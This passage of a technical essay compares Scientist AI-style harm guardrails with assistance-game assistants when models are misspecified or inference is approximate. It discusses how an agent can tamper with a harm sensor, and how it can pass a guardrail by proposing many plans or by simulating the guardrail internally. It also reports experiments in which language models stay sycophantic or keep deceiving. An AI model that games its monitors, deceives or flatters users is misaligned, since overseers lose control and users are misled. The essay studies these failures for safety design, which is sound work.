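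*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people who care about a feature tend to treat it consistently. The robot then explains in ordinary language which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on this kind of detection, but assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features. A robot with no feature for distance from a person's body can't measure how much that distance varies, so it can't ask about it. The person might still mention it when the robot asks about something else.

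### Harm and the record of harm

As long as the system records harm correctly, no predictive check can distinguish between Bengio and colleagues' two theories, one about harm that occurs and the other about harm that the system records. Suppose a sensor reports leaks at a chemical plant. Both theories predict a report whenever there is a leak, but the occurrence theory counts every leak as harm, while the record theory counts only reported leaks. If the odds start at 9 to 1 in favor of the record theory, they will still be 9 to 1 after ten years of perfect data.

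Another AI proposes to switch off the sensor to save power, and the chance of a leak on any given day is 30 per cent. Under the occurrence theory, the probability of harm the next day is therefore 30 per cent, while under the record theory it is zero. The posterior-weighted average is 3 per cent, so a guardrail with a 5 per cent threshold would allow the plan. The harm bound is 30 per cent as long as α is small enough to keep the occurrence theory, so a guardrail that used the bound would block the plan.

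If the sensor shuts off anyway, the data start to favour the record theory, which is wrong. The occurrence theory still predicts a report on 30 per cent of days, while the record theory predicts none while the sensor is off. Each day without a report therefore multiplies the odds for the occurrence theory by 0.7. With α = 0.001, the guardrail drops that theory on the 14th day, however many leaks there have been. A predictive check would fail in the same way, because the record theory now predicts the reports better.

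Bengio and colleagues warn that the theory of actual harm won't automatically be favored over the theory of recorded harm, even if harm has always been recorded correctly. They partially address this by making α small enough to keep both theories until the recorder first fails. The guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with the recorder, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

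This helps only if the recorder would fail because of an action the guardrail can block, so it does nothing about a sensor that rusts. A more complete theory would model both the leak and the broken sensor, so it would predict no reports and still count the leak as harm. The missing reports would not be evidence against it. But it would make the same predictions about reports as the record theory, so the sensor's data could never favour it over that theory, and its weight would depend on its prior.

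Designers can reduce the problem by measuring harm in more than one way. For example, an inspector who visits the plant may find a leak that the sensor missed and add it to the record. But nobody can inspect a person's reward this way. If the assistant asks her what she wants, her answer is more behaviour, which the assistant has to interpret through the same human model.

### A distance test for amortized inference

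Misspecification can also make an amortized network's answers drift from the exact posterior. This weakens one common check, which simulates data from the posterior and compares them with the real data, because the network's posterior may itself be wrong. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests the data before the network infers anything from them.

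They train a network on data simulated from an assumed model. One part of it compresses each data set into a short list of numbers, called summaries. Training also pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard bell-curve distribution. When real data arrive, the test measures how far their summaries are from the simulated ones, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

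MMD² = average similarity between two simulated summaries + average similarity between two real ones − 2 × average similarity between a simulated one and a real one

If the real and simulated summaries have the same distribution, the terms cancel and the distance is zero. With limited data, the distance will still differ from zero by chance, so Schmitt and colleagues also measure it between sets of simulated data. They set the alarm threshold at the value that only 5 per cent of these distances exceed. Unlike the method used for the robot arm, this requires no labelled examples of misspecification.

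In the simplest experiment, the network estimated two averages. With two summaries, the test detected a wrong prior but missed extra noise and a wrong spread in the data. With four summaries, it detected all three. Two summaries are enough to estimate two averages, so the smaller network could do this without keeping any information about the spread. The errors that the test missed also had little effect on the smaller network's estimates. They harmed the larger network's estimates more, although the test detected them.

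Another experiment used the drift-diffusion model, which explains how long people take to choose between two options by a gradual build-up of evidence. Schmitt and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of simulated responses with fast guesses, as if people weren't paying attention, or with very slow responses, as if their minds had wandered. The distance rose from 0.45 to 2.68 for the fast guesses and to 1.18 for the slow responses. The error in the network's posterior also rose more for the fast guesses than for the slow responses. In an assistance game, a test like this could reveal that people's slips don't follow the assumed pattern.

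The most realistic experiment concerned the spread of COVID-19 in Germany. Schmitt and colleagues trained the network on a full model of the epidemic, then simulated epidemics that lacked one of its parts. The table shows how often the test noticed, depending on how many simulated time series it had:

| Part left out | 1 series | 2 series | 5 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | About 100% |
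| Observation process | 78.9% | 80.4% | About 100% |
| Carrier stage | 63.1% | 69.0% | About 100% |

Real German data from March and April 2020 passed the test easily, and Schmitt and colleagues concluded that the model was well specified for that period. The test doesn't support such a firm conclusion, because the German data were a single series, and with one series the test failed to detect a missing carrier stage 37 per cent of the time.

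The distance is also an unreliable guide to the size of the error. In a handwriting experiment, a network learned to infer the style of the digits 0 to 4. In one version, it also received a label identifying each digit. In that version, extreme styles of the familiar digits produced a distance of 0.165, compared with 2.47 for the unfamiliar digit 9. Yet the average error was larger for the extreme styles, at 0.90 compared with 0.69.

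All these models are tiny compared with a model of the world. And even a perfect distance test could not distinguish the two theories about the chemical plant while the sensor works, because they predict identical data.

### Timing, false alarms and who can notice

A check may work but raise the alarm too late. In the earlier guardrail example, the system dropped theory B at the 34th flip and allowed a dangerous action. The 17 heads seen by then were not unusual under theory A, which gives at least that many a probability of about 16 per cent. A check that raised an alarm when this probability fell to 5 per cent wouldn't do so until roughly the 80th flip.

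When a disaster is rare, the first sign that a theory understates its risk may be the disaster itself. If it happens once in 10,000 observations, there is a 90 per cent chance that the first 1,000 include none, and then nothing in the data counts against the theory.

An assistant's misreading of a person is usually easier to detect than a wrong hypothesis class, because the assistant acts on the mistake every day, mostly in small matters. The woman in the canteen can tell that something is wrong after one unwanted slice of cake. This advantage disappears if the mistake affects only rare choices, such as which treatment she would want in an emergency.

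False alarms are a problem for both designs. An assistant may mistake a person's clumsiness for evidence of a goal missing from its model. Scientist AI has so much data that a strict check could detect errors too small to matter. A theory that puts heads at 0.49 is good enough for most purposes, but about 10,000 flips of a fair coin would typically cast doubt on it. Designers would have to decide how much misfit to accept, and a misfit that is small on average may still include a large error about a rare danger. They would also have to limit how often they test, since a daily check with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would raise about 18 false alarms a year.

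The assistance game has one clear advantage because the person already knows what the AI is trying to find out and can notice its error without a statistical test. But she has to see what the AI is doing. The AI also treats her complaint as more behaviour to interpret, so it may ignore her if it overestimates how often she errs. If the AI has changed her tastes, she may never complain.

Nobody has this kind of knowledge about a new chemical or an untried plan. If people can inspect Scientist AI's theories, as its designers intend, a chemist might spot a false assumption before anyone acts on it. But the chemist would have to know something the system had got wrong.

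A wrong model of human rationality is harder to detect from data than a wrong theory of the world, because even unlimited observation of a person can leave her goals uncertain. She may notice the mistake herself, though. If the harm can happen only once, a wrong theory of the world is probably harder to detect in time, because there may be no earlier cases to learn from and nobody who already knows the answer.

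## Which error is more dangerous when inference is approximate

Neither design will compute its posterior exactly. An assistant or guardrail built on a neural network can go wrong because its model leaves out the truth or because its output differs from the posterior the model implies. These two errors can cancel out or add up.

The guardrail that learns from coin flips can do either. Its theory A puts the probability of heads at 0.4 and of harm at 0.02, its theory B puts them at 0.7 and 0.30, and the true values are 0.5 and 0.20. After 100 evenly split flips, the exact posterior odds for A are 794 to 1. Suppose a network learns only a tenth as much from each flip as Bayes' rule requires. Its odds for A are then 794^0.1, or about 2 to 1. Its average prediction is 0.50 for heads, which is right, and 0.11 for harm, so a guardrail that used this average with a threshold of 0.1 would correctly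 block the action.

A network that counts every flip twice has the opposite effect. After 20 flips, the exact posterior of B is 0.21, so a harm bound with α = 0.1 keeps B and blocks the action. The network puts B at about 0.06, so the bound drops B and allows the action.

The sluggish network's advantage is accidental and temporary. After 1,000 flips, it assigns A the same probability that the exact posterior did after 100.

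### A case where exact inference does badly

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that a learner can do better by deliberately departing from the exact posterior. Their learner predicts a number Y from up to 50 inputs, of which only the first four matter. Its hypothesis class contains the right formula for the average of Y, but every hypothesis in the class assumes Y is equally noisy everywhere. In the data, half the points have no noise because every input and Y are exactly zero, and the other half are noisier than average.

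The best theory in the class uses the four relevant inputs. It has the smallest KL divergence from the truth and the smallest squared error, and it correctly predicts the size of its errors. The learner gave models of that size a reasonable prior, yet it came to favour theories with many more inputs. Over the first 100 data points, its average squared error was about three times the best theory's, and it was overconfident about its accuracy. When the researchers made the noise the same everywhere, so that the model was correct, the same learner did very well.

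The zero points cause the bad predictions, although they lie exactly where the best theory predicts. Theories with many spurious inputs all agree at zero, where the inputs have no effect, and disagree elsewhere. Averaging them therefore gives a forecast that is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, which matches the real pattern of noise better than any single theory can. The average has a good log-likelihood even though each theory in it is poor. Demski and Garrabrant cite a guarantee that the total log-likelihood of Bayes' rule stays close to that of the best theory. So that guarantee can hold even when the rule predicts Y badly.

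A larger class made this worse. Allowing 100 inputs instead of 50 made almost no difference when the model was correct, but when it was wrong, the learner needed much more data to recover. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with unlimited inputs it would never recover. They have not proved this for regression, though an earlier proof by Grünwald and John Langford covers a more artificial problem. Scientist AI's class includes theories of any length, so its designers can't assume that extra theories are harmless if the true one is still missing.

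The repair is to raise each theory's likelihood to a power η, between 0 and 1, before multiplying by the prior:

tempered posterior of h ∝ P(h) × P(D | h)^η

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data. (The sluggish network above had η = 0.1.) Choosing η by how well the averaged forecast predicts the data doesn't work. It gives a value near 1, because theories that predict poorly on their own can predict well when averaged. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, instead draws a single theory from each tempered posterior and scores η by how well that theory would predict the next data point, on average over the possible draws. Each theory is scored on its own, so averaging can't hide its errors. In one experiment SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4, and in the main ones it was far more accurate than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and only slightly less accurate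 when the model was right.

Grünwald and van Ommen call their wrong-model experiment "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to determine whether real data cause similar trouble. The experiment shows that such trouble can happen, on a problem small enough to recompute the posterior for 25 values of η after every data point.

Jewson describes the field of such repairs as new and fast-moving. Statisticians have proposed several ways to set the power used in tempering, such as matching the posterior's spread to the spread of estimates across repeated samples, but a single power generally can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once. If the closest theory understates a danger, tempering only delays the mistake, and the guardrail needs a different theory or a different measure of fit. Jewson reviews methods that use measures of fit less sensitive to outliers than the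 log-likelihood. These methods can lead to a different theory, but they don't guarantee that it is right about harm.

### When a network leaves its own posterior

An approximate inference network makes errors that its designers did not choose. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library for amortized inference and explains how this kind of inference can fail on unfamiliar data. The network is trained to be accurate on average over data simulated from the assumed model, so training does not determine its answers to data that the simulator hardly ever produces.

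A sampler starts from the actual data set, evaluates the prior and the likelihood for one candidate explanation after another, and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. If it converges, it returns the posterior of the assumed model, even if that model describes reality poorly. Kühmichel and colleagues warn that an amortized network, by contrast, can deviate from that posterior when real data differ from the simulations. The network's answer then reflects its training data and built-in tendencies, and may not correspond to any consistent Bayesian update.

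Suppose an AI trains such a network on the canteen model with two possible rewards, where people take their preferred food on 73 per cent of days. A real customer takes each food on 50 of 100 days. A sampler would give even odds, because each cake day cancels an apple day. But the simulator produces exactly 50 cake days only about once in two million runs, so the network's training data probably included no such record. If the network gives 99 per cent for cake, the AI will stop asking the customer which food they prefer, even though its own model implies even odds.

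Drift could also happen to push the answer towards the truth, as the sluggish network did. Nobody can count on that, and the standard calibration check won't reveal which has happened, because it tests the network on more simulations. The distance test from 2024 looks for unfamiliar data, which is more useful here. Bayes' rule offers another check. For any explanation θ,

log P(D | θ) + log P(θ) − log P(θ | D)

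should be the same number, since it equals the log-probability of the data under the whole model. Kühmichel and colleagues note that if a network supplies the posterior, variation in this number from one θ to another measures the approximation error. In the canteen, the AI can calculate the likelihood directly. At 50 cake days the two rewards have equal likelihoods and priors, so a report of 99 per cent for cake would make the two values differ by log 99, or about 4.6. The check would expose the drift. It would find nothing wrong with an exact posterior from a false human model.

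### An assistant's actions choose its evidence

An assistant acts on its beliefs about a person, and its actions determine what it observes next. If its model is wrong, this process can end in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept from economics that Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. In this equilibrium, the agent takes an action, observes the results, and adopts the theory in its class that is closest to them, and the same action is still the best one under that theory.

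*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this concept to AI. Its main example is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. At each step the AI either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects the mistake, and the user approves or doesn't. The AI's goal is to win approval. In its model, agreeing wins approval with some probability θ and correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ, so the model can't represent users who usually approve of both.

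Suppose users actually approve of corrections 90 per cent of the time and of agreement 60 per cent of the time. An AI with a correct model would learn to correct them. But if this AI starts by always agreeing, it sees 60 per cent approval, sets θ to 0.6, and infers that corrections would win approval only 40 per cent of the time. It goes on agreeing. If it starts by always correcting, it sets θ to 0.1 and goes on correcting. In general, if the AI agrees on a share s of occasions, the closest theory has

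θ = s × P(approval if it agrees) + (1 − s) × (1 − P(approval if it corrects))

With these numbers, θ exceeds 0.5 whenever s is above 0.8. An AI that starts out agreeing more than 80% of the time can stay sycophantic no matter how much data it collects.

If users approve of each action less than half the time, there is no equilibrium. When the AI agrees with people, it gets less approval than it expected, so it infers that it should correct them, but corrections also get less approval than it expected. Xu and colleagues use a broader concept, rationalizability, to cover such cycles along with stable behaviour. In their model, honesty is the only behaviour that can last if and only if users approve of corrections more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time, so it isn't enough for users to approve of corrections more often than agreement.

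They tested these predictions on language models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model had 50 rounds to maximise a user satisfaction score by agreeing with the user or correcting them, and could see its last ten rounds. As predicted, the models were reliably honest when corrections usually scored and agreement usually didn't. When both usually scored, some runs stayed with agreement and others with correction. When neither did, the models switched between the two most often.

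The results fit the theory but don't show that these models have the one-number view of users. An agent that repeats an action after it scores and switches after it fails would also stick with one action when both usually score, and switch often when neither does. With ten rounds of memory and no planned exploration, even an agent with a correct model might settle on the worse action.

Their second experiment concerns deception. Honesty earned 10 points, successful deception earned 100, and getting caught lost 100, so deception was worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught was below 45 per cent. The system prompt gave each AI a fixed range of beliefs about this chance. AIs with a range of 0 to 10 per cent went on deceiving almost every time even when they were nearly certain to get caught, while those with a range of 90 to 100 per cent stayed honest even when they were never caught.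 This matches the mathematics, in which an agent confined to a range can only move to the end nearest the truth, but it may mostly show that language models follow their prompts.

### How far this carries over to assistance games

Unlike the AI in the sycophancy model, which seeks approval for its own sake, an AI in an assistance game treats approval only as evidence about the person's reward, so it has no motive to collect it. It can still fall into the trap, which requires only a wrong model and actions that control the data.

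Suppose an assistant orders lunch for a man who prefers apples to cake but, out of politeness, accepts apples 90 per cent of the time they are served and cake 80 per cent of the time. The assistant's reward class contains two hypotheses, "prefers apples by one unit" and "prefers cake by one unit", with equal priors. It assumes that he accepts the food he prefers 73 per cent of the time and the other food 27 per cent of the time. Each acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that he prefers the served food by e, and each refusal divides them by e.

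If the assistant starts with cake, he accepts it on about eight of the first ten days, and the odds for cake rise to e^6, or about 400 to 1. If it starts with apples, he accepts them on about nine of the ten, and the odds for apples rise to about 3,000 to 1. What the assistant comes to believe he wants therefore depends on which food it offers first. Ten days of each would have correctly favored apples, at odds of e^2, or about 7 to 1. But under the assistant's model, a day of apples and a day of cake are equally informative, so it has no reason to try both.

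Tempering would help a little. With η = 0.1, ten days of cake give odds of less than 2 to 1, so the assistant would still have a reason to ask, but this protection wears off after 100 days. Milli and colleagues' maximum-likelihood robot tolerates a wrong β, but that doesn't help here because no value of β describes a man who is likely to accept both foods.

There are good reasons to expect fewer such traps in practice. Xu and colleagues assume that feedback follows fixed probabilities, whereas a person can notice what the assistant is doing and tell it to bring apples. Their results also concern an agent that chooses the action that looks best at each step, but an assistant that plans ahead might experiment if its model gave it a reason to. Few designers would give an assistant a hypothesis class with only two rewards. So the theory supports the claim that an assistant can confirm its own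 mistakes indefinitely, but neither the theory nor the experiments provide an estimate of how often it would.

Approximation error can strengthen the loop. An assistant that acts on a wrong belief may lead a person into situations that its simulator never produced, where its network may become even less accurate. The assistant may also choose badly because it has many options. Suppose it compares 100 plans that are all worth 0 to the person, and its estimates are typically off by one unit. The plan that looks best will appear to be worth about 2.5. An exact posterior from a correct model would already account for this effect, but an approximate network doesn't account for its own errors. By the off-switch formula, overestimating a plan's value also reduces the assistant's reason to wait for permission.

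### An agent chooses what the guardrail gets wrong

With a guardrail, another system does the choosing. Suppose the guardrail misjudges 1 per cent of harmful proposals and its errors are independent. A single harmful proposal has a 1 per cent chance of passing. If an agent makes 100 of them, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent

An agent can cause harm without intending to, simply by choosing the highest-reward plan that the guardrail approves. Suppose it has 900 safe plans and 100 harmful ones, and the guardrail approves all the safe plans and, on average, one harmful plan. If the agent picked an approved plan at random, it would pick a harmful one about once in 900 tries. If the harmful plans have higher expected reward, as risky shortcuts often do, it will pick one whenever the guardrail approves any, which happens 63 per cent of the time.

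The risk also depends on whether the errors are independent. If all 100 harmful plans exploit the same false belief, they pass or fail together, so the chance that any passes is 1 per cent, although the average number that pass is the same. For a disaster that can happen only once, independent errors are worse than a shared error at the same error rate, because each new plan is another chance for the disaster to happen. However, a shared error never goes away by itself. Misspecification tends to produce shared errors, and a network's approximation error can add independent ones.

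In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list as an open question how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator, and they note that neural networks are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them. Their bandit experiment provides little evidence on this question because the agent chose arms uniformly at random when they measured how often the harm bound was at least as high as the true risk. An agent that favours high rewards would choose more of the dangerous arms, where a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. The 2026 safety theorem doesn't settle the question either, since it excludes harm from uncoordinated mistakes, and a searching agent can pick out those mistakes one at a time.

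Limiting the number of attempts is a simple defence. With ten harmful proposals instead of 100, the chance that at least one passes falls from 63 to about 10 per cent. But the limit has to cover every copy of the agent. An agent might also search internally, using its own imitation of the guardrail, and submit only the plan most likely to pass.

The guardrail also has a feedback loop, which works in the opposite direction to selection. If the guardrail overestimates a risk, it blocks the action and never learns that the action would have been safe. If it underestimates a risk, the action goes ahead and the results count as evidence against its theory. The mistakes that persist should therefore be mostly overestimates of risk, except where the harm from an underestimate goes unrecorded or leaves no one to learn from it.

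Xu and colleagues propose building in such caution, for example with a risk-assessing component whose output never falls below a set floor. This suits an agent deciding whether to deceive, because its designers want it never to deceive. It doesn't help a general guardrail, because a floor above the guardrail's threshold blocks everything and a floor below the threshold never changes a decision.

They also criticise Guaranteed Safe AI, the wider programme that Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper follows. In that programme, a verifier checks a plan against a model of the world. They object that a plan can pass this check and still be catastrophic if the model is wrong. They also object that checking a fixed plan and model ignores what happens as the AI goes on learning. The first objection applies fully to Scientist AI. The second is weaker against the harm bound, because the guardrail recomputes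 the bound after each observation and the bound allows for data that the AI's own actions have shaped.

### Whether more computation helps

More training should bring a network's answers closer to the posterior, so whether Scientist AI becomes safer as computers improve depends on how reliable the posterior is.

Suppose the guardrail blocks actions with an estimated risk above 5 per cent, and an agent proposes actions whose true risk is 20 per cent. In log-odds, the network's estimates are normally distributed around the posterior, and training reduces their standard deviation from 1 to 0.5. In one case, the posterior correctly puts the risk at 20 per cent. In the other, the hypothesis class is wrong and the posterior puts the risk at 2 per cent, as theory A did.

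| Posterior estimate of the risk | Scatter | One proposal passes | At least one of 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (right) | 1 | 6% | 99.8% |
| 20% (right) | 0.5 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 2% (wrong) | 1 | 83% | Nearly 100% |
| 2% (wrong) | 0.5 | 97% | Nearly 100% |

Halving the scatter in the network's estimates makes the guardrail far more effective when the posterior is right, but slightly worse when it is wrong. With a wrong posterior, the less accurate network sometimes blocks the dangerous action by accident, while exact computation would let it through every time. In that case, an agent with 100 attempts gets past the guardrail with either network.

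So when the hypothesis class is wrong, more computation does not always make Scientist AI safer. It does for actions on which the posterior gives the right decision, which may be most actions even in a misspecified class. It also does if the posterior errs towards caution, because a network that approximates the posterior better will then let fewer dangerous actions through.

Designers can use computation to search the plausible set more thoroughly. This makes the harm bound more cautious whether or not the class contains the truth, but it only helps if the set still includes a theory that gives the harm a substantial probability. Computation can also make more theories usable, which could be its most valuable use if one of them is true or closer to the truth about harm. But Grünwald and van Ommen's learner did worse with a larger class that was still wrong. The agent may also have more computation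 and use it to search more plans.

Extra computation helps an assistant less when its model of humans is wrong. In the lunch example, the assistant already calculates its odds exactly, and those odds lead it to keep serving cake. A better network would remove drift and inflated estimates, but the assistant would follow the false human model more closely. More computation would help if the assistant used it to consider richer models of people, though, as with the chess player, some competing explanations will always fit equally well.

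### Which mistakes people can undo

A guardrail's error does harm only if an agent proposes a dangerous action that the guardrail wrongly allows, whereas an assistant acts directly on its own mistaken beliefs. The guardrail's advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more capable and makes more proposals, because one of them is then likely to trigger even a rare error.

Both errors can spread widely. An assistant that misreads politeness because its human model is wrong will do so in every household that uses it, and one guardrail may check the plans of thousands of agents. But the assistant's mistakes are usually easier to correct. Most people who get the wrong lunch can complain the next day, and many will, so the damage builds up slowly unless the assistant controls something that can't be undone or has become sure enough to override objections. A guardrail's most serious job is to stop irreversible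 actions, so a single wrong approval may leave no chance to correct the error.

Approximate inference is therefore more dangerous in the guardrail than in the assistant for the uses their designers intend. Choosing among many plans favors those the guardrail wrongly approves, and the guardrail has the least experience where mistakes would do the most harm. The assistant could be more dangerous if it could take irreversible actions without a separate check. It would then also choose among many plans, relying on a belief about the person that its own actions had helped to confirm.
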